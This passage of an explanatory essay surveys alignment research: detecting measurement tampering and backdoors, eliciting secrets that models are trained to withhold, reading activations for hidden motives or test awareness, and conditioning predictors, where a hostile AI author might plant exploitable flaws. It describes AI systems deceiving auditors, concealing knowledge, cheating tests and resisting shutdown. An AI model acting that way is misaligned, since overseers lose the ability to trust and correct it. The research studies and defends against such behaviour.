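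More formally, let f(x) be a number computed from the network's output in situation x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted situations. For a new situation x*, the method measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary among the trusted situations. A situation can look ordinary and still fail this test, and it can fail for a harmless reason. If a guard lifted the diamond into a safe and put it back between two frames, the usual explanation would no longer hold, although nobody had stolen anything. So an owner who refused every flagged plan would lose some good ones.

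The main difficulty is that nobody has an adequate definition of "explanation" for a large network. The Alignment Research Center was working on one, but thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible even with a definition.

One suggested test case is a backdoor, a hidden trigger trained into a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measured how well a set of trusted examples could account for each output, and flagged outputs they accounted for poorly. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of backdoor defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It also beat earlier methods on language models, including some deliberately obfuscated ones. This is good progress on backdoors, but a planted trigger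 is a more artificial target than the difference between a real diamond and a picture of one.

### Early experiments

The first experiments on tampering with measurements used small language models. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote the diamond vault as Python code. The vault is a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber each run some commands. Three lines of code then measure the shine and hardness of the contents and check whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always indicate the diamond is there.

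The researchers trained a model to predict the three measurements, using 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 harder ones. In a tenth of the harder programs, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there. The task was to tell these fakes from real diamonds without true labels for the harder programs.

One technique made use of failed tampering. If only some of the measurements indicate a diamond, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise such cases. They then applied it to programs where all three measurements agreed. Several techniques did better than simple baselines on the diamond programs, and the failed-tampering probe was the best one on a set of stories in which an AI sometimes deceives its auditor. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of how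 close these techniques came to a probe trained on the true answers.)

On another dataset, where the task was to tell whether a function that passes its tests is really correct, no method clearly beat the simplest baselines. The model was also much worse at predicting the measurements on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 on the diamond programs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model that predicts the measurements poorly may have little latent knowledge to extract.

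In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 deliberately unreliable models by training each of eight base models separately on twelve kinds of question. Each model answered correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and made a systematic error if it mentioned Bob. For example, when an arithmetic prompt mentioned Bob, the model treated the true total with its first digit raised by one as correct.

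The researchers then trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. As with the two reporters, the training data didn't determine whether the probe would learn the true answer or whatever the model was about to output. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79 for the truth, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to follow Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two probes. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

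Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector from the probes, without showing it any of Bob's questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over the datasets. That would still be too weak to protect the vault from a powerful planner. At that AUROC, if the detector's scores for honest and tampering plans follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that refuses 1% of honest plans lets through half of the tampering plans. If a search turns up ten tampering plans and the detector's errors are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one gets through. As Mallen and colleagues note, a weak detector can still be useful alongside other checks, provided it makes different mistakes from those checks.

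Later work on the same kind of model was less encouraging. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors; some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They thought the technique might suit low-stakes uses but needed to improve before anyone relied on it for higher-stakes ones.

### Getting models to state what they withhold

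More recent experiments concern facts that a model uses but denies knowing. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to keep a secret. The first gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied having any information about the user's gender. The second gave hints about a secret word without stating it, and the third followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal. A smaller model acting as auditor tried to guess each secret.

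The most effective techniques only changed the text given to the model, so that it continued a passage instead of answering a direct question. Using them, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and the coded instruction. They worked much less well on the secret word, unless the researchers combined them with other methods.

Reading the model's activations also helped, but not as much. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, so the secret may be absent from its activations at that moment. A predictor that forecasts faked footage, by contrast, has to use the fact of the tampering to get the forecast right. The researchers also found that, in an earlier version of the experiment, narrow training had left traces in the activations that made the secret word unrealistically easy to read, so real secrets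 might be harder to find than planted ones.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics, so the researchers did not have to plant secrets. These models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, but sometimes give true ones, so they evidently have some of the information. The researchers wrote 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts and gave each model ten attempts at every question.

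One model's answers contained 26% of the facts by default and 73% after further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. That training included nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model. Two techniques that require only control over the prompt also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no technique removed every falsehood.

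When the researchers showed the censored models their own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate, the models spotted false answers almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking a model to confess its errors was less reliable, and the smaller of the two models tested confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. Some of the successful techniques may not have made the models more honest. Training on ordinary chat data also increased the number of true answers, perhaps because it partly undid the censorship.

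### Reading activations in plain language

Other researchers have built something close to ARC's reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer any plain-language question about another model's activations. The tests included finding a secret word and detecting that further training had made a model misaligned. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that such a reader can develop blind spots for the information it is meant to reveal.

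These readers also share the original reporter's weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can train them only on cases where they already know what the activations encode. The paper's method does not require this knowledge. One copy of a language model turns an activation h into a text z, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ, so a text scores well if it preserves enough information to rebuild h.

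This removes the direct incentive to repeat human judgments, but it doesn't guarantee true descriptions, because nothing in the formula requires the text to mean what it appears to mean. The researchers kept the text readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude and by penalising large departures from that style. The finished systems captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Their descriptions usually get the general theme right but sometimes include invented details. In one check, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, converted it back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The model then changed the rhyme in its poem to match about half the time.

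Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour during coding and on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented. The pattern is at least plausible, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs after they made the test material more realistic.

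The method also helped an AI auditor investigate a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. The auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools, but it still missed the motive most of the time.

At best, these results show that current models often contain true information that they don't state, and that people can recover much of it. They don't show which of ARC's two reporters a developer would get. The censored facts are in history books, and people can check Bob's arithmetic, so a reporter that simulated a well-informed person would pass these tests as easily as a direct translator. A better test would use facts that a model works out before any person does, but that people can verify afterwards. It would also let a planner search for plans that the reporter wrongly approves, since the vault's planner would use the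 reporter that way.

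## Can we ask it to predict useful work by people instead?

Hubinger and colleagues propose giving the predictor evidence that capable people have worked on a problem, then reading what it predicts those people wrote. This requires neither the planner nor the reporter. The evidence could be the title page of a research paper, with the model predicting the rest. Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They chose it because they think it contains the hard parts of any other demanding task.

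The proposal resembles imitation learning, in which developers train a model to copy particular people. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason why an imitator should do better than the people it copies. A predictor could do better, because developers can condition it on people or circumstances that never existed. A modest version would predict the work of one real researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Researchers do much more on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of predicted best days could be very helpful.

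### Sampling instead of searching

In the new proposal, the model gives every possible paper the probability that these people would have written it, and the user draws one according to those probabilities, rather than comparing a huge number of candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. If one paper in a million would mislead its readers into doing something disastrous, the user has only a one-in-a-million chance of drawing such a paper. But if the user drew a million papers and kept the most impressive one, they would be searching again, like the vault's planner.

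Conditions also select to some extent. If P(bad) is the chance of a harmful text before the user imposes a condition c, then by Bayes' rule

P(bad | c) = P(c | bad) × P(bad) / P(c) ≤ P(bad) / P(c).

A condition that one text in ten satisfies can therefore make harmful texts at most ten times as common. A condition that only one in 100,000 satisfies could raise the chance of a harmful text from one in a million to one in ten. These are upper limits, so conditions that many texts satisfy are fairly safe, and many rare conditions are harmless too.

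The user no longer has to know what is happening behind a camera, but has to trust that the model still behaves as a predictor on unfamiliar inputs and that the author it predicts is a competent and well-meaning person. The author could instead be a hostile AI. Even good researchers make mistakes, so somebody has to check the predicted work as they would check a colleague's.

### Two prompts for GPT-3.5

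Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, set to always choose the most probable next token. They first gave it only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem" and a recommendation to take a comprehensive approach. This is a reasonable prediction, since an article with this heading probably wouldn't contain a solution.

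They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is the research group that devised the diamond vault). This time the model wrote an introduction with a claim that the report "presents a full solution" and an outline of its contents. Both answers came from the first attempt at each prompt.

The second answer at least attempts the task, so the condition made it more useful. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that it is only a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and they couldn't tell whether it was the best the model could do. OpenAI had also trained this version with human feedback, and adding the same words didn't seem to work on the base model.

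### Fiction and parody

Famous problems are rarely solved, but people often write jokes and stories about solving them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious textbook or an April Fools' joke. A model that puts a low probability on anyone being able to write the textbook yet will predict the joke.

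Their remedy is to add observations that a joke would be unlikely to produce. For instance, the post could still be there several days later, with detailed technical reviews, reliable news coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements. Suppose the model initially gives the textbook a 1% chance of being real, and that 90% of real textbooks but only 1% of jokes would get a detailed review. One review raises the chance to 48%, and a second raises it to 99% if the two are independent. An elaborate hoax could fake both, so the second review may be much weaker evidence. Hubinger and colleagues still expect that enough such observations will solve the problem.

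### The future, or a page that claims to be from it

A user might ask what researchers will publish in 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. If the model predicts what they will really publish, the user benefits from decades of work. But the model has never seen text from after its training data ends, and any page dated 2050 in that data was fiction or a mistake. It may therefore predict what someone would write today and date 2050.

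In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that models mostly did this. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when told to write from a future date. Another version often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But the evidence was messy. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and then accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years that had none.

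*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) offers a more systematic measurement, inferring the "current year" of 13 models from their choice of verb tense. On average, this year differed from the end of a model's training data by 0.85 years. Models thus implicitly encode the current year fairly well, but this result doesn't show how they would handle a page dated 2050.

A date in the prompt can change the style of the answer. According to *Chronologic* (2026), when GPT-6 is told to write something from 1884, a model trained to date texts usually places the result within four years of 1884. But GPT-6 exaggerates the period, using too many thees and thous and making women excessively pious. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found no measurable effect from asking a model to write fiction as if in a particular year between 2005 and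 2016. Prizewinning human fiction also changed very little in that period, so the model may have had little change to reproduce.

The user could instead ask about a counterfactual present in which a brilliant team has already published the answer. This avoids asking the model to predict a future that may contain dangerous AIs. But the model will predict failure if nobody today could plausibly do the work. If the prompt states that somebody has done it, the prediction has to include an explanation for a very strange event. Developers could remove from the training data whatever makes the event implausible, provided the model doesn't learn to predict their filtering. Hubinger and colleagues don't say whether the present or the future is the better choice.

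### Prompts and the model's own words

If the observations are unlikely enough, the best explanation may be that somebody is prompting a language model, because the training data probably contains such prompts. The model might then predict the rest of the prompt rather than the research requested.

A second model could screen out conditions that look artificial, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would make the remaining ones pass as real. Some features of the world are easy to check and hard to fake. For instance, a user can't readily find the factors of a very large number, but anyone can check them by multiplying. They are more hopeful about a model that recognises that it has been given a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the observations were real. It is uncertain whether training would produce such a model. They expected commercial developers to work on this anyway,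 because a model that only makes prompts longer is useless. Today's assistants answer questions, but their developers trained them to be assistants, so this isn't good evidence that they treat conditions as real.

The people in the prediction might also suspect that they are being simulated. If a company made its decisions by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates, the predicted Gates might work out from the questions that he is a simulation running a company. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how he would react.

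A related problem arises if the model infers that it wrote the text so far. It is then predicting its own next words, so any continuation it gives is correct. Hubinger and colleagues again hope for a model that predicts what would follow if the text appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. They think developers will have to solve this problem too to make a useful product.

### Dated and sourced training text

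Several of these problems arise because anyone can type "2050" or "ARC Technical Report" into a document. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers attach the real date and web address to every training document. A user could then specify the Alignment Forum's address and a future date in the same format. In the training data, a joke about 2050 written today would carry today's date, so the model would be less likely to predict one when given a future date.

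These date and address labels would appear at random points in the text, so that the model learns to predict the label from the text as well as the text from the label. Users could then have the model predict the date and address of its own output to find out what source it is predicting. The labels must be true throughout training, but false ones are acceptable afterwards, as long as the model has learned to predict its training data specifically and not any stream of text that looks similar.

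Developers have since found that labelling text by source can also speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% had no labels, because models trained only on labelled text did worse when the labels were missing. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic and format did not speed up training, and neither did quality scores. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that finer quality scores did help, but that combining them with addresses did not help further.

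*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, also describes labelling text by content type, language, subject and source. All this work suggests that adding source labels is practical. But the experiments measured how fast models learn, not whether a source's address makes a model predict serious research instead of a parody.

Researchers have studied dates less. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained a model to predict both a document's words and its publication date. The model's internal representations of dates formed a curve in chronological order. This suggests that the model learned how language changes over time, although the curve might not continue correctly past the last date in the training data.

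Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training on text in date order, so that the model always predicts the future from the past. But they note that each document comes only moments after the previous one, so the model practises short forecasts and hardly ever long ones. Strict date order may also make the model worse on older material, as it did in an experiment described in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search systems. In that experiment, strict ordering helped a model adapt to new trends, but mixing older examples back in worked best.

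### Models from 1913 and 1930

Researchers can test a model's forecasts without waiting for the future by training it only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did this with a 13-billion-parameter model and text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured the probability it assigned to each. The probabilities were lower for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the effect levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, likewise found that models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff dates, while the figures for a modern model stayed comparatively flat.

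Smaller models with more recent cutoffs did no better on elections. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports that none of its models named a first-term president elected after its training data ended. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), a model with a 1999 cutoff named Bill Clinton as the winner in both 2000 and 2008. The Constitution barred Clinton from a third term, so on this question the model seems to have named the president in office at its cutoff instead of forecasting.

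Most of these failures are weak evidence against the proposal. No forecaster in 1999 could have known who would win in 2008, and an accurate predictor should assign low probabilities to events that nobody could foresee. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie predicts a second world war is unlikely, and many people in 1930 would have agreed.

The proposal needs models that can predict research nobody has done yet. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether a model with an early training cutoff can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. In their nearest result so far, models trained on pre-1931 text solved a few new programming problems when given example programs in Python. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to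 an example. In the best case, the model inverted a cipher by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Performance is improving slowly as the models get larger.

These projects also show how hard it is to date training text correctly. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues note that modern documents can carry the wrong date, and that old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps and catalogue numbers from scanned books. A model trained on many wrong dates may learn to treat a future date as another error.

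Restricting the data also makes models weaker, at least if the cutoff is a century ago. Talkie does worse on standard tests than an identical model trained on modern web text, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closes only about half of the gap. Part of the problem is poor automatic transcription. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on automatic transcriptions of old text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. The loss in performance is much smaller with recent cutoffs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on up to a trillion tokens of date-limited web text came close to unrestricted models of similar size in language comprehension and common-sense reasoning.

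### The human ceiling

Even a perfect predictor can't use this method to produce work that people could never do. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at what any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a user asks for more than that, the only plausible author is an AI. They therefore don't regard the method as a permanent solution, but they hope it would be enough to work out how to align the next, more capable models.

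The model's own ability may set a tighter limit on how strong a condition is worth using. Suppose a model can write a decent paper but can't solve the alignment problem. A condition that implies a full solution will produce the same decent paper as a milder one. But because the stronger condition is less probable, it leaves more room for strange explanations, including a hostile author, so it adds risk without improving the paper.

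Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users should never ask for more than the model can do. They suggest listing conditions from most to least probable, measuring the quality of the work at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves. By this rule, users shouldn't use the paper's own heading, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", until a model can write such a solution. The procedure depends on somebody who can judge the work. If reviewers can't tell a better alignment paper from a more persuasive one, they may keep going long after the quality has stopped improving.

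### Competition from reward training

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that the method could compete with riskier ones. In 2023, developers used the vast majority of their computing power for pretraining. They guessed that later training mainly directed abilities the model already had rather than adding new ones. If so, careful conditioning could get nearly as much out of a model as other developers' methods could, up to the human ceiling.

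This hope has held up poorly. By 2026 the strongest systems in mathematics and software were models that developers had trained further using rewards. That fits Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came mostly from training done after pretraining.

Hubinger and colleagues foresaw one reason why this might happen. Models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps. A model that predicts a person will divide the problem in the way that suits a person, while a model trained by reward can learn to divide it in the way that suits the model. The researchers considered this a serious problem, and suggested predicting either people whose strengths resemble the model's or people whose task is to divide up work for an AI. The first fix makes it more likely that the predicted author is an AI, and the second makes it more likely that there are AIs in the author's world.

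Some reward training may itself be a kind of conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues cite a result by Korbak and colleagues about training with a penalty for departing from the base model. The ideal result of this training gives a text y a probability proportional to P(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where P(y) is the base model's probability for y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that y passes some test, the expression becomes P(y) × P(pass | y), which is proportional to P(y | pass). The trained model then writes what the base model would predict, given that the text passes the test.

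Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that real reward training works like this. Even if it does, the condition requires only that the work pass the test, not that a human wrote it. A program that cheats on its tests meets the condition as well as a correct program. On hard tasks few texts pass, so P(c) is small and the limit on harmful texts is weak. Reward training therefore brings back some of the selection for looking good that made the vault's planner unsafe.

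A developer who used only predicted human work in 2026 would therefore probably give up a lot of performance. Base models have improved much faster since February 2026, so conditioning them should also produce better results. But reward training starts from the same base models, so the performance gap may not close.

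## What if the predicted author is a hostile AI?

If a user asks a predictor for excellent research, the predictor has to estimate who would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess. The most likely source of an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. Similarly, as AI gets better at research, a predictor asked for outstanding research becomes more likely to predict what an AI would write.

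Predicting what an AI would write could be harmless if the AI is well behaved. But the predictor must also give some probability to the author being a hostile AI, one that chooses its outputs to manipulate or harm its readers. Suppose the user asks for a full solution to the alignment problem, published a year from now. People probably won't find one by then, but a hostile AI might publish something that looks like a solution and contains a flaw it can exploit once somebody builds a system that way. If that is the more likely explanation for the document, an accurate predictor will usually write the flawed solution.

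A model can predict what a hostile AI would write even if no such AI exists, because it only has to represent the possibility of one. The model doesn't have to be very capable either. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's work, and they think hundreds of such researchers could threaten humanity's survival. A weaker model would deceive less skillfully, though, so careful reviewers would be more likely to catch it.

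GPT-3.5 provided an early hint that models make predictions about AI authors. It wrote an article called "The future of AI" that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." When "This article was written by" came at the top instead, the model filled in the name Sophia. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it had used its own text as evidence about the author. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's training with human feedback may have taught the model to call itself an AI, and Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot.

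### The odds of a hostile author

Let h be the probability that the predictor gives to a hostile AI that already exists and can produce whatever evidence the user asks for. Let q be the probability that people would produce that evidence if there were no such AI. By Bayes' rule, the hostile author's share of the prediction is

h / (h + (1 − h) × q).

If h is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), the shares are:

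| Chance that people would produce the evidence | Hostile author's share |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The prior probability of a hostile AI, h, therefore limits how unlikely a condition can be and still be safe. If the probability that people would meet the condition, q, is lower than h, a hostile AI becomes the more likely author. To keep the probability of a hostile author below some small s, q has to be at least about h/s. If h is 1 in 10,000, a user who accepts a 1% risk can ask for things that people would produce one time in 100. A user who accepts only a 0.1% risk is limited to things that people would produce one time in ten.

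A hostile AI that can match any condition is the worst case, because it reaches the earlier limit on harmful texts, P(bad)/P(c), exactly.

But to match a condition, a hostile AI has to anticipate what the user will ask for and choose to provide it. If only one in 100 hostile AIs would do so, the share in the middle row falls from 50% to about 1%. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many hostile AIs wouldn't bother and that the floor would then be lower. They also note that a model might explain an astonishing paper by inferring a world in which alignment research is further along, which would raise q. The formula shows how the risk grows, but nobody can calculate h or q for a real model, so we can't use it to show that a particular prompt is safe.

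The relevant probabilities are also the model's, which may differ from the user's. If a user thinks a nuclear war is fairly likely, but the model represents international politics more accurately and assigns the war an extremely low probability, the user may go below the floor without noticing. For a prediction about the future, the user can first check what probability the model assigns to the event. This is harder for a prediction about an alternative present.

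A user can safely ask for a lot if hostile AI is unlikely, but then there is also less danger to avert. The predictions are unsafe when hostile AI is likely, which is when people need them most. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning reduces the total risk from AI only if somebody finds a way around this problem.

### Conditions that make AI unlikely

One approach is to describe to the model a world in which nobody can build a powerful AI. The description could include news of a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a collapse in trade, or a large solar flare. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive to continue their work for a long time. These events only have to be plausible enough for the model to predict what would follow.

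These conditions reduce the chance that a hostile AI will appear later, but not the chance that one already exists and is faking the evidence. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that a hostile AI appears during the year and a 0.01% chance that one already exists, and the user wants work that people would produce one time in 100. Without a disaster, the probability that a hostile AI wrote the work is about 50%. Evidence of a disaster that had a one in 10 chance of happening lowers this to 9%, because it rules out all the later AIs. With a one in 100 disaster the probability is back at 50%, and with a one in 1,000 disaster it rises to 91%, because a real disaster becomes less likely than an existing AI faking the evidence. So a user should choose the most likely event that would stop AI development, which probably isn't a nuclear war.

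Asking about a shorter period also leaves less time for a hostile AI to appear. But people do less research in a month than in a decade, so the user would have to divide the problem into parts and request a separate prediction for each. Hubinger and colleagues warn against giving the model one prediction's output as the starting point for the next, because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If each of three such steps has a probability of 1 in 100, the whole chain has a probability of 1 in a million, and the hostile share is 99%.

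Separate predictions avoid this, but the risk still adds up across them. If each has an independent probability p of coming from a hostile author, an average of one in every 1/p predictions will be hostile. With p at 1%, a hundred predictions have a 63% chance of including at least one hostile text. The total risk is much lower if the individual risks are correlated. For example, the model might assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to hostile AI being possible, with the user unsure which. All the predictions would then be safe or unsafe together, and further samples would add no risk.

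Majority votes can help with simple questions. If three independent predictions each have a 1% chance of a hostile author, the chance that at least two do is 0.03%. But people can't combine three research papers by voting. Voting also doesn't help if a single hostile output can do damage, for instance by attacking the computer it runs on.

The user could also start smaller by asking how to condition predictors safely. People are more likely to make progress on that than to solve alignment, so the predicted answer should be less likely to come from a hostile AI. The user would still need a reason to trust the answer, and the predicted researchers may well conclude that no safe method exists.

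### Old text and text without AI

Developers could train the model only on text from before powerful AI was plausible, instead of describing a world without AI. The floor then depends on how likely a hostile AI would have seemed at that time. A model trained only on pre-1931 text has almost no reason to expect a machine, let alone a hostile one, to write a research paper.

Several groups have built such models, though mostly to study history and forecasting. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Luo and colleagues trained a larger model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens with a 1913 cutoff. It correctly answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions, compared with 77% for a modern model about half its size. On a harder set it got 28%, little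 better than guessing.

The low scores are partly due to the tests being in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some common-sense questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern model's fell from 66% to 54%, which was still well ahead. Levine and colleagues, whose model Talkie has a 1930 cutoff, estimated in April 2026 that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. They thought this would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was far from able to solve the alignment problem.

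A more recent cutoff would sacrifice less. As described earlier, models with recent cutoffs have performed nearly as well as unrestricted models of the same size on some language tests. A model trained on text up to 2019, for example, would also have some material on modern AI, which alignment research needs. But if the user asks it for text from 2035, it may reasonably expect powerful AI to exist by then, and so may again predict what a hostile AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest predicting no further than the present, which limits how much new research the user can get.

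They also consider training a model on all the data and then asking it about an alternative past. For example, a user might tell a model trained on data up to 2022 that a nuclear war took place in 2020. The data contains plenty of evidence that there was no such war, so the model may treat the prompt as fiction or infer that somebody has manipulated the record. A model that represents its own existence as a fact might also predict that every alternative past leads to the development that produced it.

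Experiments with historical text suggest that modern models have trouble confining themselves to a period. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) compared small models trained from scratch on texts from five periods with larger, already trained models that were trained further on the same texts. Only the larger models leaked information between periods. In *Chronologic*, a modern model scored 98 on knowledge of the past, while the conversational version of Talkie scored 23. But when the test measured which answers a model assigned the highest probability, Talkie's base version did best in every category, because models trained on recent text can assign a higher probability to modern phrasing than to authentic phrasing.

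Keeping later writing out of a collection of old text is also difficult. TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals that began before 1913 and continued long after, which the library had listed under their starting year. By the most lenient scoring, one version of the model recalled 0.6% of events after its cutoff, but it recalled only 20% of earlier events, so a more capable model might reveal more leaks.

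Leaks matter even more for the related proposal to keep recent text but remove everything an AI wrote. The model is meant to learn that its training data may mention AI but never includes AI output, and so never predict an AI author. If even a little AI text gets through the filter, this rule no longer fits the data, and training will push the model away from it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a hostile AI could also persuade a person to write what it wants, and that text would pass even a perfect filter because a person wrote it.

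### Making a well-behaved AI the likely author

The odds so far leave out well-behaved AI systems. Suppose people would produce the requested work one time in a million, but a well-behaved AI would do so one time in 100. With the same prior as before, the chance that the author is a hostile AI falls from 99% to about 1%. The possibility of a well-behaved AI author has become more important since 2023, because AI systems now produce work that people have tried and failed to do.

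A user could encourage this explanation with conditions under which developers coordinate better, test more thoroughly, or announce that they have found a safe design. Hubinger and colleagues raise the obvious objection that anyone who knew which design was safe could simply build it. Conditioning on a world with more caution or openness than ours could still help. But if the model assigns a high probability to the announced design failing, the announcement is evidence of a mistake or a deception. They therefore recommend such conditions mainly as a backstop, in case a prediction meant to exclude AIs includes one anyway.

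Another way is to change what the model expects of AI in general by changing its training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI by discarding about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the training data. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

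The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. They had invented documents to match 2,671 of these questions and used the rest to test whether the effect would spread to questions without matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

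| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples was much more effective than removing text about AI. The bad examples raised misaligned choices slightly on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. Choosing at random would give 50% misaligned choices, so differences between rates near 50% may partly reflect models that didn't understand the question well.

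Most of the benefit remained after Tice and colleagues trained the models further as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained with bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can correct a behavior more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. The good examples lowered scores on standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

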